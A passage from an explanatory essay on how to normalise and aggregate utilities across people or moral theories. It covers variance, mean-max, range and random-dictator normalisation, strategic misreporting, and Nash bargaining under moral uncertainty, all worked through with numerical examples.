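However, changing some decisions matters more than changing others. Utilitarians would rather decide whether a million people die than whether someone gets a pinprick. The paper therefore favours multiplying the probability of changing the decision by how much the change is worth to the theory. This worth is again the difference between A and B, so the theory's power is now proportional to the sum of its squared differences, which is proportional to its variance. The proof requires measuring this worth on the same normalised scale used to make decisions.

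Variance is the only measure that follows from some version of each definition. Range and median deviation follow only from versions of the first, and mean absolute difference only from a version of the second. The authors also consider the version that leads to variance the most natural one for each definition, so they conclude that variance normalisation is the best of the statistical rules.

Applying the second argument to Ana and Ben means assuming that D is as likely as any other option to be in close contention. With D on the list, Ana's squared differences over all pairs add up to 3,808, of which 3,656 come from pairs that include D. Her weight is low mainly because a little extra influence would be worth so much to her if D were about to win, which would never happen because Ben doesn't want D either.

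### A random policy as the baseline

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, found mean-max normalisation more appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he interprets the average as the expected utility of a random policy, where a policy is a plan for what to do in every possible situation. An agent with a single utility function then has the job of moving the outcome from random to best. Setting the difference in utility between these two to 1 for each utility function gives each an equal chance of moving the outcome from random towards its own optimum.

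The gap also measures the value to an agent of knowing their own preferences. Without that knowledge, they could do no better than choose at random, so the gap is the most utility they would give up to get it.

Armstrong thought the worst outcome had no comparable significance, and worried that using it as a baseline would invite extortion. But he found that range normalisation had the best formal properties of the rules he examined. It treats a utility function and its negative alike, and duplicate options don't affect it.

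His main complaint about variance was that irrelevant information can affect it. Imagine that a coin toss determines whether Ana and Ben face a decision that matters only to her or one that matters only to him. A policy specifies what to do in each case. Now suppose that, before Ben's decision, they also learn whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected, with equal probability. Neither cares about the star, but a random policy can now choose differently for each colour. A good choice for one colour will often offset a bad choice for the other, so Ben's expected utility varies less between policies. His standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so his weight relative to Ana's rises by 41%. Mean-max normalisation avoids this because the star doesn't change the expected utility of Ben's best policy or of his average one.

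In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong restated most of these rules in terms of the maximum utility an agent would pay to replace one policy with another. For range normalisation, the agent pays to take control from a nemesis who would choose whatever is worst for them. With all four options, Ana would pay 40, since she would choose A and the nemesis would choose D. For mean-max normalisation, she pays 14 to take control from someone who chooses at random. For mean-min, she pays 26 to have the random chooser replace the nemesis.

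The mean absolute difference of an agent's utilities is the average utility she would gain by replacing the worse of two randomly drawn options with the better one. Variance can't be interpreted this way because it squares the differences.

"Paying utility" means accepting a loss somewhere outside the decision. Ana's 14 and Ben's 5.75 are still in different units, but the restatement shows which replacement is assumed to be worth the same to everyone under each rule.

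### The problem of counting options

The decision under mean-max normalisation can depend on how we define a random policy. Suppose D is off the list and there are two ways to carry out C, with no difference that matters to Ana or Ben. Listing both raises Ben's relative weight from 1.23 to 1.375, just above 4/3, so B wins instead of C. If we list A twice instead, A wins.

It can also be unclear whether to randomise over actions or over results. If a machine does A when someone types "A", B when someone types "B", and nothing otherwise, it will almost always do nothing when someone types at random. Choosing at random among the three results would give each a probability of one third.

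Decisions that lead to further decisions cause similar trouble. Suppose that A leads to a choice between twenty variants that Ana and Ben consider equally good, while B and C lead to no further choices. If the random policy picks uniformly among the 22 final outcomes, it ends in A 20 times out of 22. Ana then has little to gain over the random policy, Ben has a lot to gain, and his relative weight falls to 0.08, so A wins easily. If the policy picks uniformly among the three initial choices instead, C wins. Neither way of counting is clearly right.

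With infinitely many options, there may be no obvious way to average an agent's utility over them. For example, a council might be able to build a square park of any size up to some limit, and a resident's utility might be proportional to the park's area. The resident's average utility is a third of its maximum if every side length is equally likely, but half if every area is equally likely.

Variance normalisation also depends on how we count options. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal say.

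MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond by giving each option a size, or "measure", with the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option also splits its size, so both variances stay at 54. The sizes can still add up to 1 when there are infinitely many options. If extreme outcomes have small enough sizes, the variance can be finite even for some theories that have no best option, such as total utilitarianism, on which adding more happy people always makes the world better. Variance normalisation can therefore handle these theories, while range and mean-max normalisation cannot because they need a best option.

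Someone still has to choose the sizes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", meaning the probabilities that person would assign to the options before learning anything about the world. People may have different priors, so a group would have to agree on one.

The choice matters a lot for mean-max normalisation. If A, B and C have sizes a, b and c, Ben's relative weight is (10b + 6c)/(10a + 3c), which can take any positive value, so any of the three options can win, depending on the sizes. Variance normalisation is much more stable in this case. As long as all three sizes are positive, Ben's weight stays between 6/7 and 4/3 and C wins.

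Adding D removes this stability. If A, B and C share the remaining size equally, a size of 1.3% for D is enough to make B win under variance normalisation, and 1.7% is enough under mean-max. Weighting options by size prevents duplicates from distorting the average, but it doesn't justify including an option that everyone rejects.

Commenters on Armstrong's 2018 post also noted that listing every action or policy is often impossible in realistic cases, and that an adversary might exploit any method of listing them. One commenter suggested averaging over only the theories' preferred policies. For Ana and Ben, those are A and B, since D is nobody's favourite.

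## Random-dictator normalisation, 2019

Averaging over the agents' favourite options amounts to letting a randomly chosen agent decide. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong made this random dictator the baseline for a new normalisation. He still liked the idea behind mean-max, but a random policy can choose options that no agent would consider sensible. He thought this was a more fundamental problem than the difficulty of counting options.

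To apply his rule, we first find the policy each agent would choose if it alone decided. The random dictator follows each of these policies with equal probability. If the agents are moral theories, it follows each theory's policy with a probability equal to our credence in that theory, meaning how confident we are in it. Each agent's weight is then

weight = 1 / (expected utility under the agent's own best policy − expected utility under the random dictator).

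We multiply each agent's utility by this weight and by its credence, and choose the policy with the highest total.

Ana would choose A and Ben would choose B, so the random dictator gives an even chance of A and B. Each of them values that lottery at 5 and their own favourite at 10. Both gaps are therefore 5, and dividing by them gives these totals:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
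| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| D | −6 | 0 | −6 |

C wins. D does not affect the weights because neither Ana nor Ben would choose it. C would still win if Ana valued D at −3,000, whereas all six statistical rules chose B when D was on the list.

### A second choice that everyone shares

One commenter worried that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everybody's second choice. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) illustrates this with 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same other option second. A random dictator gives that option no chance, although it looks like an obvious compromise.

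Armstrong replied that this is a problem with using the random dictator to make the decision, and his rule uses it only to set the weights. Suppose that n agents each value their own favourite at 1, a shared option at 1/2 and everything else at 0. Under the random dictator, each agent has a 1/n chance of getting 1, so every gap is 1 − 1/n and all the weights are equal. Ignoring this common weight, each agent's favourite totals 1 and the shared option totals n/2. With two agents they tie, and with three or more the shared option wins. With 1,000 agents, it would win even if each valued it at only slightly more than 0.001.

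### Links to range normalisation and to Segal's weights

With two equally weighted agents, the random dictator picks each agent's favourite half the time. Each agent's gap is therefore half the difference between their utilities for the two favourites. Halving everyone's gap doesn't change any decision, so the rule is equivalent to range normalisation over the range between the two favourites. For Ana and Ben, this is the zero-one scale without D.

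The two favourites therefore always tie. A third option beats them if the two agents' positions for it on this scale add up to more than 1, as they do for C.

With three or more agents, the gap depends on every other agent's favourite, not only the worst of them. The rule is then mean-max normalisation with the average taken over a list of the agents' favourites, with one entry per agent.

Suppose n people are dividing a stock of goods, and each cares only about their own share and would take everything if made dictator. The random dictator gives each person everything with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a person's gap is 1 − 1/n times their utility for the whole stock. That factor is the same for everyone, so the weights are in the same proportions as Segal's. For the 100 loaves of bread, the gaps are 5 for Ana and 50 for Ben, so Ana again gets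 25 loaves and Ben gets 75.

### Copies, branches and infinite lists

Under mean-max normalisation, listing C twice made B win and listing A twice made A win. Neither change affects the random dictator. If A is listed twice, Ana would choose one of the copies, and it doesn't matter which because she and Ben are both indifferent between them. If A had twenty equivalent variants, she would still choose one, and the probability of getting some version of A would still be one half.

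The rule also works for infinite lists of options, as long as every agent has a favourite. If one resident wants the largest possible park and another wants no park, the baseline is an even chance of each, so nobody has to decide whether to average over side lengths or areas. However, like range and mean-max normalisation, the rule can't handle theories that have no best option.

### Weights that depend on the other agents

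In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong had distinguished individual normalisations, which rescale each agent's utility independently of the other agents, from collective ones, which can also use the others' utilities and credences. Range, mean-max and variance normalisation are individual. Random-dictator normalisation is collective, because an agent's gap depends on what the others would choose.

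Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben, and her favourite is C. The random dictator now picks A, B and C with equal probability. Ana's gap rises to 5.33 and Ben's falls to 4.33, so Ben's weight relative to Ana's rises from 1 to 1.23. If Cara's favourite is D instead, Ana's gap is 16.67 and Ben's is 6.67, so Ben's relative weight is 2.5. If she values D at 10 and the other options at 0, B wins. The rule therefore prevents D from affecting the weights only while D is nobody's favourite.

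This breaks Börgers and Choo's separability axiom, because Cara's preferences change the exchange rate between Ana and Ben. It also means that the order in which we combine agents can matter, so the method fails one commenter's proposed requirement that combining some of the agents first and then combining the groups should give the same result. Suppose we combine Ana and Ben first and treat them as a single agent with twice Cara's credence. The pair's favourite is C, so the random dictator picks C two times out of three and D otherwise. C now wins, although B won when we combined all three at once.

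### Ties and infinite weights

If an agent has several favourites and the others care which one that agent would pick, the rule doesn't specify a baseline. In the most extreme case, an agent doesn't care about the decision at all. Suppose Cara is indifferent between all four options and would choose among them at random. The random dictator then picks D one time in twelve. Ana's gap is 8 and Ben's is 5.25, so Ben's relative weight is 1.52, and Cara has changed the winner from C to B despite having no stake in the decision.

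One way to avoid this is random serial dictatorship, in which a second randomly chosen agent breaks the first one's ties, and so on. Ana or Ben would then choose in Cara's place, both gaps would be 5 again, and C would win.

Breaking ties in this way doesn't prevent sudden changes when agents are nearly indifferent. Armstrong says that his rule, like mean-max, is continuous in the data, so small changes in utilities have only small effects on the normalised utilities, but this is true only as long as nobody's favourite changes. Suppose Cara values both A and D at about 10, and B and C at 0. If she slightly prefers A, the random dictator picks A two times out of three, and Ben's weight is half of Ana's. If she slightly prefers D, Ben's weight is 2.5 times Ana's. A tiny change in Cara's preferences can therefore multiply Ben's weight relative to Ana's by five.

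An agent's weight becomes infinite if the random dictator is already optimal for that agent, because the gap is then zero. Armstrong points out that this happens only if every other agent's favourite is also one of this agent's favourites. Giving this agent absolute priority therefore still leaves plenty of options, and we can use the other agents' normalised utilities to choose among them.

But the remaining options may not include a good compromise. Suppose Cara values A and B at 10, C at 9.9 and D at 0. The random dictator always gives her one of her two favourites, so her gap is zero and she gets absolute priority. This rules out C, so Ana and Ben have to settle for A or B, even though C is worse for Cara by only a hundredth of her range.

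### Double counting

Armstrong was also concerned that the rule counts an agent's credence twice. Suppose we have a credence of 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in another, and each theory scores its own favourite option 10 and the other's favourite 0. The random dictator follows the first theory nine times out of ten, so its expected score is 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second. These fall short of the maximum by 1 and 9, and dividing by those gaps gives the first theory nine times the weight of the second. We then multiply by the credences, which are also in the ratio of 9 to 1, so the first theory ends up with 81 times the weight.

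When two theories are opposed in this way, the ratio of their weights is the square of the ratio of their credences. This makes a compromise option less likely to win. Suppose two theories score the options with Ana's and Ben's utilities. If credences counted only once, C would win whenever our credence in Ana's theory was between 43% and 54%. Counting them twice narrows this range to between 46% and 52%, and outside it the more probable theory's top option wins.

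Agents who agree get the same boost. Suppose there are ten equally weighted agents, nine of whom value one option at 10 and another at 0, while the tenth has the opposite preferences. The nine have gaps of 1 and the tenth has a gap of 9. With equal weights, the majority would count for nine times as much as the tenth agent, but under this normalisation it counts for 81 times as much. Partial agreement also produces a boost. If the nine all have different favourites, but each values the other eight agents' favourites at 9, their gaps are 1.8 and the ratio is 45 to 1.

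The tenth agent has so little influence because it has so much to lose under the random dictator. Someone who let weights depend on other people's preferences in order to protect minorities would hope for the opposite. Armstrong said he wasn't sure how much of a problem the double counting was. It seems serious if we want an agent's influence to be proportional to its credence, or a group's to its size. A commenter suggested using the aggregate's own choice as the next baseline, but expected this to make the double counting worse.

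### The square-root repair

One possible fix, which Armstrong mentions, is to replace each credence with its square root. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1. If we use them in both the baseline and the final sum, the random dictator follows the first theory three times out of four, so the gaps are 2.5 and 7.5. Dividing by these gaps favours the first theory by 3 to 1, and the square roots in the final sum favour it by another 3 to 1. The first theory therefore has nine times the weight of the second, which matches the ratio of their credences.

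However, this depends on how we count theories. Suppose the first theory comes in two almost identical versions, and we have a credence of 0.45 in each. The square roots of those credences add up to 1.34, compared with 0.32 for the second theory. The ratio is about 4.24 to 1, and squaring it gives 18 to 1. Splitting the theory in two has doubled its advantage. Splitting it into nine would bring back the original ratio of 81 to 1.

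Armstrong had noted that fixes of this kind have continuity problems, and this example shows why. As the two versions become more alike, the ratio stays close to 18 to 1. Once they are identical and we count them as one theory, the ratio drops to 9 to 1.

Ordinary credences avoid this because two credences of 0.45 add up to 0.9, so splitting a theory makes no difference. But if larger credences are to count for more, only multiples of the credences add up in this way, and these give 81 to 1 again. We could also leave each theory's own favourite out of its baseline, which gives 9 to 1 for the original two theories but almost 50 to 1 if we split the first theory in two.

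### Lying about preferences

People can lie about their preferences, a problem that doesn't arise with the scores of moral theories. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

The random dictator is strategy-proof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one and choosing the option ranked first on it. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you want your true favourite at the top.

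As Armstrong pointed out to a commenter, his normalisation doesn't share this immunity. Suppose Ana reports that C is worth 0 to her instead of 4. Her gap is still 5, because it depends only on her utilities for A and B. C's total falls from 2.2 to 1.4, which leaves A and B tied for first at 2. If a coin toss decides between them, Ana's expected utility is 5, more than the 4 she would have got from C. Ben's falls from 7 to 5. Any reported value for C below 3 would have worked.

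No choice of baseline can remove such incentives completely. Gibbard proved that if there are at least three options, a strategy-proof scheme that never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers must be a random dictatorship, though some people may be more likely than others to be the dictator. His proof covered schemes in which people submit rankings without ties. In an unpublished 1980 paper, the economist Aanund Hylland extended the result to schemes that also use how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dutta and colleagues later gave a simpler proof, assuming that each person has a single favourite option and that the scheme chooses an option if it is everyone's favourite.

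If everyone has the same favourite option, every normalised sum chooses it. But none of these rules is a random dictatorship, since each can choose a compromise like C. Hylland's theorem therefore implies that each of them sometimes rewards lying. Dutta and colleagues note that if people can't distinguish utilities that differ by less than some fixed amount, there are strategy-proof schemes besides random dictatorship. As that amount shrinks towards zero, these schemes get closer to random dictatorships.

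Nobody gains by lying under the random dictator, but another lottery can sometimes make one person better off without making anyone worse off. The random dictator gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 5 each. A lottery with a five-sixths chance of C and a one-sixth chance of A would also give Ana 5, but would give Ben 5.83. Gibbard proved that if there are at least three options, a strategy-proof scheme can always avoid this inefficiency only if one person dictates the result. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of extending the random dictator to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof.

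### Exaggeration under different rules

Every rule can reward lying, but the lies that work differ between rules. The table shows the results without D if Ana reports her utility for C as 0.

| Normalisation | Honest choice | Choice if Ana reports C as 0 | Ana's true expected utility after lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | C | A or B (tie) | 5 |
| Random dictator | C | A or B (tie) | 5 |
| Mean-max | C | B | 0 |
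| Variance | C | B | 0 |

The lie lowers the average of Ana's reported utilities and increases their variance, so mean-max and variance normalisation give her less weight, and B wins. A smaller lie can still help her under variance normalisation. If she reports C as 3, her utilities are the mirror image of Ben's, so all three options tie, and choosing one at random gives her an expected utility of 4.67.

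Ana has to know what Ben will report to find this lie. In *Comparing Utilities* (2020), Abram Demski believes the best way to vote strategically under range normalisation is to pick a threshold, then give every option above it the highest possible score and every option below it the lowest. If everyone does this, the rule becomes approval voting, in which people approve or reject each option. He says variance normalisation is strategy-proof if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes.

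The argument that variance normalisation gives theories equal power helps explain this difference. If its assumptions hold and Ana is one of many voters, her chance of changing the winner from one option to another is proportional to the difference she reports between them. Her gain from that change is proportional to the true difference. She therefore wants to maximise the sum, over all pairs of options, of the reported difference times the true difference.

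Variance normalisation fixes the sum of the squares of Ana's reported differences, so she does best when these are proportional to her true differences, which means reporting honestly. Reporting C as 0 would reduce her expected gain by about 8%. Range normalisation limits only the largest difference she can report, and the same lie increases her expected gain by about 5%. Under range normalisation, she does best by giving the highest score to every option above her average and the lowest score to every option below it. C is worth 4 to her and her average is 4.67, so she gives it the lowest score. Ben's average is 5.67 and C is worth 7 to him, so he gives it the highest. If Ana and Ben are the only voters and both follow this strategy, all three options tie.

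One of those assumptions, that every pair of options is equally likely to be close, is unrealistic. With D back on the list, D has no chance of winning, so reporting how terrible it is only reduces Ana's weight. If she reports D as 0 instead of −30, C wins instead of B under range, mean-max and variance normalisation, and she gets a utility of 4 instead of 0. Random-dictator normalisation removes this incentive to misreport, because her utility for D doesn't affect her weight.

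Demski says that Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting theory, also warned him that people's beliefs about the result differ widely in practice, and that the strategic voting variance normalisation encourages is particularly bad. Demski came to think that range normalisation was probably better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly good system. He also notes that preventing people from lying might not be enough, because range normalisation would still give them an incentive to make their actual preferences more extreme.

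Lying doesn't necessarily make the result less fair. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studied the division of goods using range normalisation when people can misreport their utilities. Reported utilities must always rise as people get more goods, but never at an increasing rate. Sobel considered the divisions that would result, roughly speaking, if everyone had the same income and traded at market prices. He showed that each can result from reports that nobody can gain by changing on their own.

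With only loaves of bread to divide, equal incomes lead to an even split. Honest reports give Ana only 25 loaves, but she can get about 50 by claiming that 50 loaves would satisfy her almost completely. Each of her first 50 loaves then adds about 1/50 to her normalised utility. Ben's fifty-first loaf can't add that much to his, because his first 50 would each have to add at least as much, and his total would exceed 1. If Ben makes the same claim, neither of them can gain much by changing their report. Random-dictator normalisation gives the same weights here, so the same false claims work under it too.

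### Choosing a harmful favourite

Under random-dictator normalisation, agents can also affect one another's weights through what they would choose as dictator. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that if agents could choose which option to submit to the random dictator, they might give up a little of their own utility to make the baseline much worse for others.

Suppose there is a fifth option, H, which is worth 9 to Ana and −30 to Ben. If Ana submits H instead of A, the baseline becomes an even chance of H and B. Her expected utility under it is 4.5, so her gap rises from 5 to 5.5. Ben's expected utility is −10, so his gap rises from 5 to 20. His weight relative to Ana's falls to 0.275. A then wins, so Ana gets 10 instead of 4 by threatening Ben with an option that is never chosen.

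Making the random dictator rely on reported utilities wouldn't prevent this, because Ana could report that she slightly prefers H to A. Ben could retaliate if there were an option worth 9 to him and −30 to her. Both gaps would then be 20.5, and C would win again. But if only Ana has such an option, she gets the outcome she wants. Armstrong had worried that using the worst outcome as a baseline would encourage extortion, but his own baseline can encourage it too.

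The commenter added that two agents might agree to submit the same option. Suppose three agents each value their own favourite at 10 and the other two agents' favourites at 0, so that every gap is 6.67. If two of them submit an option that they both value at 9 and the third values at −30, the third agent's gap rises to 26.67. The two allies' gaps fall to 4, because each also benefits when the random dictator picks the other, whereas Ana's gap rose a little when she submitted H on her own. A unit of the third agent's utility then counts for only 15% as much as a unit of either ally's.

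## The random dictator as a fallback in bargaining, 2019 to the present

Random-dictator normalisation uses the lottery over agents' favourites to weigh one person's gain against another's. The same lottery can also serve as a floor for agreements. If Ana and Ben can always draw lots for who decides, neither has much reason to accept anything worse than the draw. Treating the draw as the outcome if they fail to agree makes their choice a bargaining problem, for which economists have had a standard solution since 1950.

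### Nash's bargaining problem

That year the mathematician John Nash described bargaining in terms of two things. One is the set of utilities the parties can reach together, including by lottery. The other is the disagreement point, or fallback, which is what each receives if they reach no agreement. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

(Ana's utility − Ana's fallback) × (Ben's utility − Ben's fallback),

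among the agreements that leave neither of them below their fallback.

Suppose for now that Ana and Ben both get 0 without an agreement. A and B each have a product of 0, because one party gains nothing, while C has a product of 4 × 7 = 28. A lottery with a five-sixths chance of C and a one-sixth chance of A is worth 5 to Ana and 5.83 to Ben, which gives a product of 29.2, the highest available.

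Comparing agreements by the product of gains doesn't require a common unit of utility. If Ben's utilities triple, his gain from every agreement triples, and so does every product, so the same agreement still has the highest product. But tripling his utilities changed which option had the highest raw sum.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets out the four axioms from which Nash derived the product. Rescaling anyone's utilities must not change the agreement. No feasible alternative to the agreement may be better for someone and worse for nobody. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Finally, removing an outcome the parties would not have chosen must not change what they choose. Bargaining theorists call this axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which keeps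 the options fixed and lets preferences vary.

We can see how the axioms lead to the product by adding an imaginary option F that is worth 0 to Ana and 11.67 to Ben. The lotteries between A and F then form a straight line through C. We can rescale Ben's utilities so that A and F are mirror images. This puts the parties in identical positions, so the first three axioms require them to settle on an even chance of A and F, worth 5 to Ana and 5.83 to Ben on his original scale. If we then remove F, they can still reach the same pair of utilities with the lottery between C and A, so the last axiom requires them to choose it.

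### No worse than drawing lots

In the early 1980s the economists Joel Sobel and Hervé Moulin studied a condition called midpoint domination. It requires each of two parties to get at least the average of its fallback utility and the most it could get while the other stays at its fallback. With n parties, each must get at least the expected utility of a 1/n chance of being dictator, where the dictator gets the most it can while the others stay at their fallbacks.

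When Ana and Ben both have a fallback of 0, these dictators would choose A and B, so the condition guarantees each of them the 5 they would get from the random dictator. Nash's agreement gives Ana exactly 5 and Ben 5.83.

Nash's agreement always meets the condition. Any change from it that raises one party's gain by some percentage must lower the other's by at least the same percentage, because otherwise introducing a small chance of that change would raise the product of the two gains. A party can lose at most 100% of its gain before reaching its fallback, so the other can at most double its own. Each party therefore has at least half of the largest gain it could have.

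Moulin proved that midpoint domination and Nash's independence axiom together single out Nash's solution. With F on the list, an even chance of A and F is the only agreement that gives both parties at least as much as drawing lots between those two options. Removing F then leads to the lottery between C and A, as before, without using symmetry or rescaling.

This is a strong argument for the product if one accepts independence and thinks nobody should do worse than under the draw. But the guarantee depends on the fallback. If failing to agree led to D, Ana's fallback would be −30, and midpoint domination would guarantee her only −10.

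### Exchange rate or floor

Random-dictator normalisation fails even the simple requirement that nobody do worse than under the random dictator. It chooses C, which gives Ana 4, although the lottery that set her weight would have given her 5. Moving from the lottery to C lowers Ana's utility by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, and the rule counts a unit of utility equally for both, so C has the higher total.

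If the random dictator is instead the fallback, Ana can refuse C. A lottery with probability p of C and 1 − p of A gives Ana 10 − 6p and Ben 7p. Both get more than 5 only if p is between about 71% and 83%. The product of their gains, (5 − 6p)(7p − 5), is greatest when p is 65/84, or about 77%.

| Rule | Choice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | Even chance of A and B | 5 | 5 |
| Normalised sum | C | 4 | 7 |
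| Normalised sum with a floor of 5 each | 83% C, 17% A | 5 | 5.83 |
| Nash bargaining from 5 each | 77% C, 23% A | 5.36 | 5.42 |

The third row separates the two effects of bargaining. A floor alone prevents Ana from losing but gives Ben all of the improvement. Nash's product also divides the improvement between them. Both guarantees hold only before the draw, since about three times out of four Ana still ends up with C and a utility of 4.

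Nash's solution also implicitly maximises a weighted sum, in which each party's weight is 1 divided by that party's gain at the agreement. Here the gains are 0.357 and 0.417, so Ben's weight relative to Ana's is 6/7, the weight at which A and C tie. Every lottery between A and C therefore has the same weighted sum, and no exchange rate could make the 77% lottery the only one that maximises the sum. Nash's solution selects that lottery because of where the parties started.

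### Moral theories as bargainers

In 2019, the year Armstrong proposed his normalisation, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied Nash's solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the parties, and the credence in each theory becomes an exponent:

(first theory's gain)^(first credence) × (second theory's gain)^(second credence).

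Raising the credence in a theory moves the agreement towards the option it ranks highest. Splitting a theory with credence 0.9 into two identical versions with credence 0.45 each makes no difference, because multiplying two equal gains, each raised to the power 0.45, gives the same result as raising one of them to the power 0.9. The square-root repair to Armstrong's rule failed this test.

The exponents also avoid the 81-to-1 ratio that Armstrong's rule produced for credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, bargaining from the worst point gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. Bargaining from the random dictator gives the same result, because no alternative to the draw is better for both theories. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the option favoured by the more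 probable theory is chosen 90% of the time.

This is proportional, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Greaves's undated slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Under bargaining from the random dictator, this person should eat meat with 90% probability, however wrong it is on the second view.

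In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a third option offers a compromise between two theories. Each theory assigns 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.7 to the third option. Bargaining from a fallback of 0 selects the third option for any credence between 30% and 70%. Summing range-normalised utilities would select it over the same interval, so bargaining is not needed to explain the compromise.

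### Choosing a fallback for theories

When people bargain, the fallback is meant to be what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and that there is "not obviously any empirical fact of the matter" about what would happen if the theories disagreed. They therefore choose a fallback by looking for one that gives sensible verdicts.

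They list several candidates for the fallback. One is the worst point, which combines each theory's lowest utility, even if no single option is that bad for all of them. These lowest utilities can be taken over all options or only over the Pareto frontier, the outcomes from which no theory can gain without another losing. Another candidate is the random dictator. The fallback could also be something external, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

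If Ana's and Ben's utilities are the scores of two equally probable theories, these fallbacks lead to different choices.

| Fallback | Scores at the fallback | Choice | Scores at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point, all options | −30 and 0 | B | 0 and 10 |
| Worst point, Pareto frontier | 0 and 0 | 83% C, 17% A | 5 and 5.83 |
| Random dictator | 5 and 5 | 77% C, 23% A | 5.36 and 5.42 |
| Doing nothing, if it leads to C | 4 and 7 | C | 4 and 7 |

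The product removes the problem of units, but somebody still has to choose a fallback. That choice is harder to defend for theories than for people. Ana can refuse C by pointing to what she would otherwise get, but a theory can't leave the bargaining. And if someone chooses a fallback because of its verdicts, they can't then cite it as independent support for those verdicts.

The fallback can even give an improbable theory complete control. Suppose a theory with 99% credence favours option A, a theory with 1% credence favours option B, and there are no other options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition implies that B is chosen for certain if the fallback is the worst option on the 1% theory's scale and, on the 99% theory's scale, the gap between B and the fallback is more than 99 times the gap between A and B. The 99% theory then gains so much from any agreement that further improvements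 hardly affect the product. With the random dictator as the fallback, B is chosen 1% of the time.

Greaves notes in her slides that bargaining gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory on which every option is equally good. No option is better than the fallback on that theory, so one factor in the product is always 0 and every permitted choice ties. We would have to leave such a theory out of the product.

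### A proposal to experiment on rats

D affects only the first row of the table above. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own example of such an option, Abdullah awards philanthropic grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
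| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The disease mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. The migraine researchers would inject rats with one randomly selected chemical after another. Neither theory favours the migraine proposal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that Abdullah should choose between the other three proposals exactly as if nobody had submitted it.

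Whether he does so depends on the fallback. If his credences are equal and the fallback is the worst point among the three serious proposals, eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. If the worst point also covers the rat experiments, the all-species theory's fallback drops from 10 to −50, and cash transfers win by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Range normalisation also switches from eradication to cash transfers when the rat experiments are included.

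Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining and normalised sums do about equally well here, because both can avoid the problem by considering only the Pareto frontier. The random dictator needs no such restriction. If each theory has a single favourite, that favourite is on the frontier, since any other outcome would be worse for that theory.

However, removing an option on the frontier can change the random-dictator fallback. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, calls a rule that derives a disagreement point from the set of feasible outcomes a "disagreement function". With such a function, Nash's independence axiom no longer guarantees that removing an unchosen option leaves the final choice unchanged, because the axiom assumes a fixed fallback. If we remove B from Ana and Ben's list, Ben's favourite becomes C. The random dictator now gives an even chance of A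 and C, worth 7 to Ana and 3.5 to Ben, and no agreement improves on that for both. Ana's utility has risen from 5.36 to 7 because we removed an option that had no chance of being chosen.

### A verdict that softened

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with maximising expected choice-worthiness, which weights each theory's scores by its credence and adds them. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of this approach, though they said the matter was not clear-cut. They repeated that tentative verdict in the abstract of the working paper (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023). In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called it an open question whether bargaining or a sum with normalised scores is better.

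One of the draft's main objections was that bargaining can give a different answer when someone combines separate decisions into one, and the other concerned lotteries. Maximising Nash's product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise more slowly as gains grow, so bargaining favours options that are fairly good on every theory over options that are excellent on one and poor on another.

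Nash bargaining seems attractive for James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or animal welfare. Many people in his position want to divide the money, even if each theory values every extra pound given to its cause equally. In that case, Nash bargaining can recommend a split, whereas maximising the sum of the theories' utilities gives everything to one cause unless all divisions tie.

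However, bargaining also permits James to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winner, since each theory gives this the same expected score as dividing the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the people who want to divide it would be equally happy with the coin, so they don't count the option of dividing it as a point in favour of bargaining. The objection also applies to Ana and Ben, because their agreement is a compromise between expected utilities and the draw may still leave one of them with very little.

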